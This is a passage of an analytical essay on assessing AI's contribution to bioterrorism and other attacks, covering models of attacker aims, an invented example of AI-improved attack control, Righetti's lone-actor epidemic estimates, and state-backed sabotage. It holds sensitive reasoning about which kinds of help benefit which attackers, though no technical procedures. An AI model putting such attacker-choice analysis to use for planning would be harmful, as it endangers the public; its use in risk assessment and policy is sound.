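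Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers than novices. A disgruntled virologist acting alone would have no group to hold them back and would already be used to failed experiments. AI might add less to a virologist's knowledge than to a novice's, but it could still help with the parts of an attack outside the virologist's training. A scientist acting alone may have sent the anthrax letters, although the sender does not seem to have been trying to kill many people.

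## How do an attacker's aims change which AI help matters?

AI help adds to the danger only if it improves an attack that someone would choose to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo could have used help in making its nerve agent deadlier. The Rajneeshees, who wanted voters too ill to leave home, had no use for a deadlier disease. To work out which kinds of help matter, an assessor needs some account of how attackers choose between attacks. There are four main ways to model this:

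- Under random choice, experts estimate how likely the attacker is to pick each option, much as they would estimate the chance of an earthquake.
- Under the worst case, the attacker always picks the option that does the defender the most damage.
- With a stated objective, the analyst writes down what the attacker wants and assumes the attacker picks whatever achieves the most of it.
- With uncertain objectives, the analyst considers several possible sets of aims, gives each a probability and works out the attacker's best choice under each. Analysts call this adversarial risk analysis.

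### Attackers as random events

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) treated attackers' choices as random in its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, in 2006. It compared 28 biological agents and divided an attack into a tree of 17 stages. At each branch, experts estimated the probability of every outcome, including decisions such as which of eight types of target to attack. DHS multiplied together the probabilities along each path and the expected deaths, then added up the results for each agent to rank them.

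DHS asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the method. Their 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, called it a "fundamental problem" to treat terrorists' decisions as purely random, like natural disasters. Terrorists can look for weak points and change their plans when defences improve, so the probability that they choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

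The National Academies gave the example of a discovery that completely changed scientists' estimate of how effective an agent was. In the DHS model, the expected deaths would change, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would not. Similarly, if a chatbot made one attack much easier, analysts using such a model could raise the attack's chance of success, but the simulated attackers would still choose it as often as before.

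Parnell, Borio and three other members of the review committee made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They wrote that before September 11, experts using this method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as a weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But any one of thousands of possible plots is unlikely, and a low estimate for it is not a problem as long as analysts add up the estimates for all the others too.

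In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. That may be true, but reasoning in an analyst's head is hard for others to check, and someone has to repeat it whenever the attackers' options change. Brown and Cox (2011) add in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers may know more about some of their options than the defenders do. Probabilities based on the defenders' knowledge could then be badly wrong.

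### Maximizing what?

The National Academies recommended that DHS model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe US defences and "seek to maximize the achievement of their own objectives". This wording covers restrained attackers as well as those who want as many deaths as possible, since a group's objective might be to empty a city centre without killing anyone. The National Academies also wanted DHS to keep its main focus on death and illness but add economic, environmental and agricultural losses.

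The models they offered as examples were narrower. One would have changed every terrorist decision in the DHS tree into a choice of whatever caused the most expected damage. Another came from Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review. In their model, the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has prepared. Without that last step, the government's problem is to find:

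minimum over defences *d* of [maximum over attacks *a* of damage(*d*, *a*)]

In Brown and colleagues' numerical example, each of three attacks causes 10 units of damage if the government spends nothing. With a budget of 3, the best defence it can afford reduces the damage to 6, 8 and 7. Preparing a response to the two worst attacks lowers the damage from each to 6.5, which is the best the government can do. Brown and colleagues let the user measure damage in any way, such as deaths, but they assume the attacker is trying to increase whatever the defender is trying to reduce.

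The National Academies based this assumption partly on an al-Qaeda training manual. They acknowledged that other terrorists "may have different priorities", but argued that this would only improve the results for a defender trying to minimize deaths. This is correct, because an attacker who wants something else cannot cause more expected deaths than one who picks the deadliest option from the same list. But an assessor who knows the maximum still doesn't know which attack a restrained group would choose, or what kind of help would change its choice.

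DHS objected that these models amounted to worst-case planning. To maximize deaths, an attacker would have to know which early choices would lead to the most deaths, and even the US government could not always predict that. The relevant consequences are the ones attackers expect, and DHS had no data on those. It also thought that terrorist organizations' aims were too complex to reduce easily to a formula. These are good reasons not to use the worst case as a forecast. But the National Academies said that they were not asking DHS to predict what terrorists would do, and described the result as a "conservative estimate of risk".

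DHS also drew criticism from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organization, which complained that the department's assessments emphasized high-consequence scenarios and gave little consideration to what was known about adversaries' intentions and capabilities.

### Finding out what attackers want

Analysts who want to model an attacker's objectives have to identify them first. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, adapted a method that usually begins with interviews of the decision makers. They could not interview al-Qaeda's leaders, so they used the organization's writings and statements. They separated al-Qaeda's basic objectives from those it pursued only as a means to something else.

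Whether a group treats killing as a means or an end affects which AI help it would want. A group that kills soldiers to make an army withdraw might accept a less violent way of achieving that, but a group that wants the deaths for their own sake would not.

*Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* derived separate sets of objectives for al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Hezbollah from their leaders' statements and writings. This is much better than assuming that all three want the same thing. But leaders also use statements to recruit, threaten and reassure people, so they may exaggerate some aims and hide others. A list of objectives also doesn't show how much of one objective a group would give up to get more of another, which an analyst needs to know to predict the group's choices.

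Adversarial risk analysis allows for some of this ignorance. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a group mainly wants disruption and a 20% chance that it mainly wants deaths. The analyst works out the group's best attack for each aim, then assigns the first attack a probability of 80% and the second 20%. The attack probabilities are then outputs of the analysis, as the National Academies wanted, but the analyst still has to supply the probabilities of the aims.

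Banks and Anderson, in *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, use a related method in another appendix to the 2008 review. They generate many random sets of costs for a smallpox attack and count how often each decision is best. This shows how uncertainty about consequences affects the choice, but a full adversarial risk analysis would also vary what the attacker wants.

### An invented example

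The following numbers are invented and do not describe any real group or weapon. An attacker can choose between two attacks. Attack M has a 2% chance of success. If it succeeds, it kills 1,000 people and causes 100 units of disruption. Attack C has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it kills nobody and causes 40 units of disruption. Failed attacks do no harm and leave the attacker no worse off, and doing nothing is worth zero.

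A maximizing adversary cares only about deaths, so the expected values are:

M: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

C: 0.20 × 0 = 0

A restrained adversary values disruption but subtracts half a point for every death, perhaps because deaths cost the group support:

M: 0.02 × (100 − 0.5 × 1,000) = −8

C: 0.20 × (40 − 0.5 × 0) = 8

The maximizer chooses M and the restrained attacker chooses C. The restrained attacker would rather do nothing than carry out M, even though M would cause more than twice as much disruption as C if it succeeded.

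Now suppose an AI model triples M's chance of success to 6%. The maximizer's best result rises from 20 to 60. For the restrained attacker, M's value falls from −8 to −24 because the attack is more likely to cause deaths the group doesn't want. C remains the group's best option and is still worth 8.

If the AI model triples C's chance of success instead, the restrained attacker's best result rises from 8 to 24. C still has no value to the maximizer, who stays with M. An evaluator who tested only for help with M would miss that the model had made the restrained attacker three times as likely to succeed. The number of deaths that either change adds depends on how many attackers of each kind there are.

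Researchers may have already made this kind of mistake when testing how AI could help scammers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) discusses studies of how well language models write convincing phishing emails, which try to trick people into handing over money or information. In 2012 Cormac Herley argued that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, because anyone who still replies is likely to be easy to fool. If he is right, those scammers might gain little from a model that writes more convincing emails, and more from one that is good at finding gullible people.

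Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer another explanation for why they saw no drastic increase in phishing after ChatGPT's release. Writing the emails may never have been the main obstacle, since one monitoring group recorded a sudden drop in attacks when a provider of free web domains shut down. Their figures are now too old to show how much AI contributes to phishing, but they are still a good reason to check what attackers are trying to do before choosing a task to test.

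### How better control can cause more deaths

Suppose the attacker has a third option, attack N. It has a 20% chance of success and would cause 60 units of disruption, but it would also kill 200 people unintentionally. The restrained attacker rejects it, because its value is:

0.20 × (60 − 0.5 × 200) = −8

Then an AI model helps the attacker confine the attack's effects, and the number of deaths if it succeeds falls from 200 to 20. The value of N becomes:

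0.20 × (60 − 0.5 × 20) = 10

This is more than the 8 points that C offers, so the restrained attacker switches to N.

| Attack | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per attempt | Value to the restrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | −8 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| N with poor control | 20% | 200 | 40 | −8 |
| N with better control | 20% | 20 | 4 | 10 |

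Each attempt by the restrained attacker now carries 4 expected deaths, up from zero. The AI model made attack N much less deadly, but it also made N acceptable to a group whose previous attack killed nobody. Making an attack more controllable can therefore increase deaths. Hummel and Burpo's warning about "tunable" viruses describes the same possibility.

A small improvement in control can be worse than a large one. The restrained attacker prefers N to C once N would kill fewer than 40 people. Just below that threshold, expected deaths jump from zero to almost 8 per attempt. Further improvements in control reduce expected deaths again, to zero if N would kill nobody.

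A worst-case model would not capture any of this. A maximizer who had N as an option would choose the version with poor control, because it has 40 expected deaths, twice as many as M, and would have no use for the extra control. The worst case is therefore 40 expected deaths both before and after the AI model becomes available, even though the risk from the restrained attacker has gone up. The National Academies' point still holds, because the restrained attacker never causes more deaths than the maximizer.

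Safeguards can also lead attackers to switch methods. The National Academies note that terrorists may respond to protective measures by, for example, bombing planes instead of hijacking them. Suppose N would kill 50 people, which makes it worth 7 to the restrained attacker, slightly less than C. If a safeguard cuts C's chance of success from 20% to 15%, C's value falls to 6. The attacker switches to N, and the expected deaths per attempt rise from zero to 10. A developer who makes one attack harder should therefore check what the same attacker would do next, though this is not a reason to leave C unprotected.

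### Where the method breaks down

These calculations assume that attackers know what their attacks will do. Suppose the restrained attacker believes that an AI model's advice will cut N's death toll to 20, but the advice is wrong and N would still kill 200. The attacker chooses N expecting an average of 4 deaths per attempt, but the true average is 40, ten times what it would be if the advice worked. Mistakes can also save lives, since a restrained attacker who overestimates the deaths from N will reject it.

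Nobody can measure the weights either. In the example, the restrained attacker subtracts half a point per death, but no captured document is likely to contain such a number. The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism*, written after September 11, tried to determine what terrorists value and concluded that no simple, unambiguous answer was possible. Terrorists keep secrets, and conclusions based on their targets and statements are "necessarily indirect and often speculative".

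Some of these results depend more than others on the exact weight. With better control, N beats C across a wide range of weights, for any attacker who subtracts less than one point per death, but with poor control the attacker must subtract less than a tenth of a point. An attacker who is indifferent to deaths would therefore choose the uncontrolled version, with its 40 expected deaths, without wanting to kill anyone. Guy Bartkus, who seems to have cared little about passers-by in Palm Springs, may have been closer to this type than to either of the other two. Only an attacker who positively values deaths would prefer M to C.

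A fixed weight per death is also too simple, because a group's supporters might tolerate a few deaths and then turn against it after one more. Failed attempts also usually hurt the attacker, through arrests or embarrassment. If each failure took 10 points from the restrained attacker, C would be worth no more than doing nothing. N with better control would still be worth 2 points, so the group might attack only if it had the extra control.

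Most models also assume that attackers weigh costs against benefits and have constant, ordered preferences. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, questions this assumption. A group's preferences can change quickly, as happened in Kabardino-Balkaria under a new leader. An analyst can repeat the calculation with new weights, but only after noticing the change.

Averaging the aims of a group's factions can hide a dangerous faction. Suppose half of a group subtracts half a point per death and the other half subtracts nothing. An analyst who used the average, a quarter of a point, would value N with poor control at 2 and predict that the group would choose C. But if the indifferent half broke away, as the Real IRA broke away from the Provisional IRA, it would choose N. Analysts should therefore model factions that could act alone as separate attackers.

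Finally, the result depends on which attacks the analyst has thought of. Before N was on the list, it seemed that the restrained attacker would never kill anyone. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this a central weakness of AI risk analysis, since nobody can assign a probability to a harm they haven't imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probabilities and losses. A list of aims can also be incomplete. Neither attacker in the example cares about getting caught, but the Rajneeshees' plan depended on nobody suspecting an attack.

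## Do rare mass-casualty attackers still dominate the expected deaths?

The invented example compared single attempts, so it left out how many attackers of each kind there are. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, has tried to estimate how many deaths a year to expect from lone actors who want to start an epidemic, and how many more AI might add.

His model covers individuals and very small groups who release an engineered virus. It leaves out states, larger organizations and every other weapon, so it captures only part of the risk from maximizing adversaries.

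### The six numbers in the model

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. The table gives his central estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes an estimate.

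| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford an attempt | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
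| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The AI estimates are for a hypothetical system with no safeguards. In a controlled trial, this system would enable an extra ten in every hundred STEM graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza within three months, and would help them write a plan that a panel of national security judges would rate satisfactory. The mid-2025 chatbot in the novice trial that Transformer describes had no such effect.

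Experts disagree strongly about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. Forecasts have also underestimated AI's laboratory skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biology and biosecurity experts, whose survey answers Righetti also uses, expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but later testing showed that it already had.

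Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in at least a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years, so about half would give up each time the time doubles. He based these rates on past plots, studies of how lone attackers prepare and the expert survey, and checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships.

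The survey's median estimates of a STEM graduate's chance of success were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these with the persistence rates gives roughly the 1% in the table:

(16% × 0.8%) + (8% × 3.5%) + (8% × 7%) ≈ 1%

More than half of the successes come from the 8% who last a year. Even an AI system that guaranteed them all success would raise the overall rate to only about 8%. To reach 11%, it would also have to help people who give up within months.

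Operational success means overcoming practical obstacles such as detection. Several of Righetti's summary tables label the percentages for this step as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his detailed calculations use them as success rates. That reading also fits his view that PhDs would find it easier to pass off their work as legitimate. For novices, his text gives 50% but the detailed table has 26%. Using 50% would roughly double their share of the risk.

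The last two numbers describe what happens after a release. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. The surveyed experts split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a suitable virus, so he relied more on private conversations for his 20% estimate. For deaths, he used the record of natural epidemics, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

### How many people want to cause an epidemic?

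Righetti defines intent as spending at least a month in a given year on a serious attempt. He uses four methods to estimate how common such intent is.

Past attempts to obtain CBRN weapons are the closest to the behaviour in question. He found 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Spread over about 21 million STEM graduates, that gives:

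(13 × 0.5) ÷ (21 million × 30 years) ≈ 1 in 100 million per year

Many of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, but other attempts probably never became public. He assumes the two errors roughly cancel out.

He also looked at other kinds of violence. In the United States there is about one mass shooting a year for every 12 million adults, and worldwide about one airline pilot in 3 million deliberately crashes a passenger plane each year. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than either. His closest comparison is with plots to assassinate US presidents, of which he counts 32 since the Second World War. He gives their rate as about 0.1 per million people a year in his main text but 1 in 400 million in his appendix, which is 40 times lower. The appendix figure is right, since there were 32 plots in nearly 80 years among an average of about 175 million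 adults.

Another method starts from the number of people whose beliefs could justify an epidemic. Righetti estimates, partly from the size of online forums, that 450,000 Americans hold such apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views. Most would reject violence, but he thinks between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of those who accepted it might act in a given year, and only some of them would choose a disease. This gives an estimate of one American attempt every ten years, with a range from one every seven months to one every 180 years. He considers this an underestimate because the method omits attackers with no clear ideology.

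Finally, he used forecasts from the 46 experts and from 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Some forecast as many as 100 attempts a year per million biology PhDs. He suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats the forecasts as an upper limit.

There is no formula for combining these four results into one number. The final estimate in Righetti's appendix is 1 in a billion per person per year, but the model uses 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, which is 30 times higher. If the model's rates also apply to people who would fail, they imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide. That is far more than 13 cases in three decades, so either most attempts stay hidden or the rates are too high.

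The rate for biology PhDs ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Righetti gives them a higher rate than other graduates because they are more likely to think of using a virus and to expect success. He also cites Bruce Ivins, the scientist suspected of sending the anthrax letters. But one suspect, in an attack that did not use a contagious disease, is too little evidence to tell whether PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other graduates or no more likely.

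Public records are also a poor guide to the number of attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend such an attack. Terrorism comes in waves, so even a complete count of past attempts might not predict how many will occur in the next decade.

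### What the model finds

Righetti estimates the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone actor at 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1% with AI (0.15% to nearly 13%). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000). If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year.

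With AI, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with less intent. On the central estimates, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it.

Multiplying the numbers in the table gives values close to the two epidemic probabilities, but it gives about 3,800 and 28,000 deaths, roughly double the published figures. The published figures are medians from 100,000 simulations in which Righetti drew each number from its range.

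On Righetti's central estimates, lone actors trying to cause an epidemic would account for more expected deaths a year than the 5,582 that the *Global Terrorism Index* recorded for all terrorism in 2025, but only if they had AI's help. They would cause no epidemic in about 99 years out of 100.

Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI, their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This increase in deaths is about half the increase that Righetti estimated. Their interval for deaths with AI was 550 to 250,000.

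The reviewers' support is weaker than their medians suggest. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Some of their ranges did not overlap, and they also disagreed about intent. Several thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, while others thought the opposite. One pointed out that most past bioterrorists were not trying to kill 10,000 people.

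### If intent is ten times rarer

Restraint affects this model mainly through intent. If more of the people who could make a virus would refuse to use one, fewer will try, but an epidemic that does happen will be just as deadly. Suppose intent is ten times rarer in every group, both with and without AI:

| | Righetti's estimate | Intent ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 2,000 | 200 |
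| Expected deaths per year with AI | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Deaths added by AI | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Cost of the added deaths | about $100 billion | about $10 billion |
| Risk with AI ÷ risk without it | 7 | 7 |

The cost figure uses $8.75 million per life, in line with US government practice, and excludes economic damage. A tenfold reduction is not an extreme assumption, since the gap between Righetti's appendix and his model is more than tenfold for STEM graduates.

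Whether a model crosses an absolute threshold can therefore depend on attackers' intent. If a developer required extra safeguards for any model that added 5,000 expected deaths a year, this model would need them under the first set of numbers but not the second. If the rule instead applied to any model that tripled the risk, this model would need them in both cases, because intent cancels out of the ratio.

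Overestimating intent leaves the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it unchanged only if intent is equally overestimated in every group. Suppose biology PhDs have the intent that Righetti assumes, but everyone else has the rate of 1 in a billion from his appendix, which AI then doubles. Multiplying the central estimates gives an annual epidemic probability of about 0.12% without AI and 0.28% with it, an increase of only about 2.3 times. The increase is smaller because most of the people AI newly enabled would be very unlikely to want to attack, and the system would no longer cross a threshold set at three times the baseline.

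Intent also would not cancel out if AI changed it. Righetti assumes that intent doubles among people without biology PhDs because an easier attack would tempt more of them. Much larger changes in ability and intent would compound. If 10% of STEM graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, his model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If instead only their intent rose, to one in a million, it gives fewer than 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial could measure the change in ability but not the change in intent.

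### Why a few attacks can cause most of the deaths

Deaths from conventional terrorism are also spread very unevenly across attacks. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. The average attack killed about four people, but the September 11, 2001 attack on New York killed 2,749, about 7% of all deaths in the data.

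They found that the severity of attacks has a heavy tail, which means that very large attacks are rare but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the pattern was close to a power law:

frequency of attacks that kill *x* people ∝ *x*^(−2.38)

If this pattern continued indefinitely, only about 4% of the attacks that killed at least 100 people would kill at least 1,000, but those few would account for about 42% of the deaths from all attacks in that group.

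If the exponent is below 2, each tenfold increase in attack size adds more deaths than the one before, so the total depends mostly on the largest possible attack. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.5 for deaths and injuries from chemical and biological attacks, which would put these attacks in that range. However, they had data on only 19 attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest, on the Tokyo subway, was too high.

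The power law is less certain than it first seemed. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found that two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well. The chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007 was between 11% and 35%, depending on the curve. They also concluded that the rarity of chemical and biological attacks at every size outweighed their heavier tail. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, notes that the power law holds for different types of weapon but not within individual regions or for particular tactics.

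The data show that an average from ordinary years can badly understate the long-run death toll. The heavy tail does not show what attackers wanted, however, since some of the larger attacks, like the Omagh bombing, may have killed more people than the attackers intended.

Epidemics have an even heavier tail. Righetti gave his reviewers an example in which an outbreak has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is:

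(0.5 × 10,000) + (0.4 × 100,000) + (0.1 × 10 million) = 1,045,000

He gives the total as 1.4 million, but the numbers add up to about 1.05 million, and 96% of it comes from the least likely outcome. In real data, too, rare and very deadly events account for much of the average. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

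A heavy tail also matters here because his headline results are medians. Expected harm is normally a mean, which a few very bad simulations can pull far above the median. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided data, the intervals he reports imply means about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths should use the means, even though they depend most on the simulations with the least evidence behind them.

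### Can anyone trust the multiplication?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each one does. For cybercrime, the estimates can be compared with records of real attacks. For sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed any of the three numbers, so no later evidence can show that an estimate was wrong. The paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold, and gives no figures for the number of attacks or the deaths.

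Estimates of the number of attempts are weak in other work too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how smaller conflicts could affect catastrophic terrorism. It expresses more confidence that these conflicts would help attackers succeed than that they would lead to more attempts or deadlier ones.

Righetti answers that developers and governments have to decide anyway, and that a simple model at least shows which assumptions they disagree about. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to trust the total. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a hundredfold error in the estimate of intent becomes a hundredfold error in expected deaths. People are also bad at telling very small probabilities apart, so 1 in 10 million can feel much the same as 1 in a billion.

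Another problem is that a large enough harm can make up for any small probability. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, as many as the reviewers' median estimate with AI. Someone could justify almost any precaution by proposing a terrible enough scenario, and no data could show that its probability was one in a billion instead of one in a million. Limiting the analysis to harms with some precedent, as Righetti does by using natural epidemics, reduces this problem but could exclude a real danger that is unprecedented.

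Some of the errors understate the risk. Righetti warned his reviewers that splitting an event into many steps can make it look too unlikely, because people who succeed at a hard step are often unusually skilled and determined, and so more likely to succeed at the next one. Forecasts based on past data can also be too low. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply to Clauset and Woodard, gives the example of someone in 1864 forecasting how many US presidents would be killed in office over the next 40 years. The forecast would have been zero, but assassins killed three.

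Some decisions do not require a precise estimate. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the deaths that AI adds. On Righetti's numbers, it would save 6,000 expected lives a year, worth about $50 billion. If intent were ten times rarer, it would save 600, worth about $5 billion. The safeguard would be worthwhile in both cases if it cost society less than $5 billion a year, including the research it slows down, and would not be worthwhile in either case if it cost more than $50 billion. The dispute about intent matters most when the cost is between those two figures.

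## What do attackers seeking disruption or deniability gain from AI?

*Disruption* is harm caused by interrupting services, commerce or public life, rather than by killing or injuring people. *Deniability* means an attacker can avoid being identified or can credibly dispute responsibility. Many attackers want one or both, and AI can help them without making any attack deadlier.

### Why most attacks go unclaimed

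Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed, even though analysts often describe terrorism as a way of sending a message. According to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), groups claimed about 60% of attacks in the 1970s, fewer than 15% in the 1990s and between 8% and 13% a year from 2018 to 2022. Claims rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, largely because Hamas and Iran-backed groups claimed attacks on and after October 7, 2023.

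Two separatist groups from Balochistan, in Pakistan, claimed responsibility for 95% and 86% of their attacks, because a group demanding territory gains little if nobody knows who is making the demand. Between 2021 and 2024, anarchists claimed 77% of their attacks, jihadist groups about 30% and right-wing extremists 11%. These rates are probably too high, because analysts can seldom attribute an anonymous attack to any group or ideology.

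Some attackers keep their role secret, as the Rajneeshees did for about a year. An attacker that loses secrecy can still keep deniability if people suspect it but cannot prove anything. A group that merely doesn't claim an attack may have neither, because everyone already knows who did it. Staying silent takes no skill, so AI matters mainly to attackers who want secrecy or deniability.

Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, attribute much of the silence after attacks to conflict within groups. Leaders tend to know that killing civilians loses them support, but cannot fully control the people who carry out attacks. New recruits have less experience, find unprotected targets easier to attack and may want to impress their comrades. When they kill civilians, their leaders do not claim the attack, to protect the group's reputation.

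Data from the Global Terrorism Database fit this explanation. In a sample of about 22,000 attacks, groups claimed 16% of those on military and government targets and 12% of those on civilians. After Abrahms and Conrad accounted for other differences, such as the number of deaths, groups were 29% less likely to claim an attack on civilians. Between 2001 and 2011, the Taliban claimed 42% of its attacks on military and government targets but 27% of its attacks on civilians, which its code of conduct prohibited.

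Leaders might also order attacks on civilians and then disown them, which would produce the same numbers. Abrahms and Conrad point to captured documents in which al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders privately treated civilian deaths as a political liability. These documents are good evidence about those leaders, but most groups have left none.

In *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, Kearns (2021) used data from 160 countries and found that investigators or others had attributed about half of all unclaimed attacks to a specific group. Silence therefore often fails to hide the attacker. Abrahms and Conrad had found no link between the death toll of attacks on civilians and whether groups claimed them, but Kearns found that groups claimed these attacks more often when the death toll was high, so some groups evidently want credit for killing many civilians.

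Researchers also disagree about whether foreign sponsors press the groups they support not to claim attacks. An article in *Small Wars Journal* argues that they do, but Abrahms and Conrad found no consistent effect, and in one of their models sponsored groups claimed slightly more attacks. *Time is of the Essence* proposes that the value of a claim changes as a group gets older. In *Credit Claiming in the Age of Publicity and Surveillance*, Avdan, Hoffman and Onder hypothesize that groups that often claim attacks are less likely to survive, especially in countries with advanced communications. If they are right, better AI surveillance could give groups another reason not to claim attacks.

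An attacker can also lie about who was responsible. American University (2014) describes groups that claim attacks they did not commit, blame a rival for their own attacks, or blame a rival for somebody else's. AI-generated audio and video could make such lies more convincing, and CSIS expects extremists to use this fake media to make false claims in the confusion after an attack.

An unclaimed attack is therefore weak evidence of restraint. The leaders may have opposed the killing, ordered it but feared the consequences, or had nothing to do with it.

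### State-backed sabotage in Europe

Governments have a particular reason to want deniability, because an attack might lead to war if the victim can prove who was responsible. European governments accuse Russia of using arson, explosives and other sabotage to weaken support for Ukraine. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, denied the accusation again in September 2026.

Counts of these attacks differ widely. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, added 41 incidents to ICCT's earlier list, bringing the total to 151 since February 2022. The list includes only cases that the researchers could confidently attribute to Russia (The Moscow Times, 2026). German security agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year* (Cole, 2026)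 reports that Poland had faced at least 20 suspected attacks in 2026 by early November. A count that requires strong proof misses the most deniable attacks, while one that includes every suspicion may contain ordinary accidents and crimes.

The trend in attacks is clearer than their total number. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports the most recent figures, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. The IISS found that sabotage rose by 16% in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. The IISS thinks that Russia's overall intelligence activity in Europe declined over the same period, so a larger share of it now involves physical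 damage.

Russia increasingly relies on people other than its own officers to carry out sabotage. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that the risk intelligence firm Dragonfly estimates Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. This is partly because European countries expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. The IISS found that most of the replacements are unskilled people recruited online, often criminals or people in vulnerable circumstances. Some do not know what is in the packages they carry.

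Using such people makes an attack easier to deny but harder to control. In July 2024, parcels caught fire at courier depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. Germany's domestic intelligence chief later said that the parcel in Leipzig might have brought down a plane if its flight had not been delayed. The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026) reports the IISS's concern that the sabotage campaign could end in a mass-casualty attack. Dragonfly also sees growing signs of lethal intent, so the danger may not come only from accidents.

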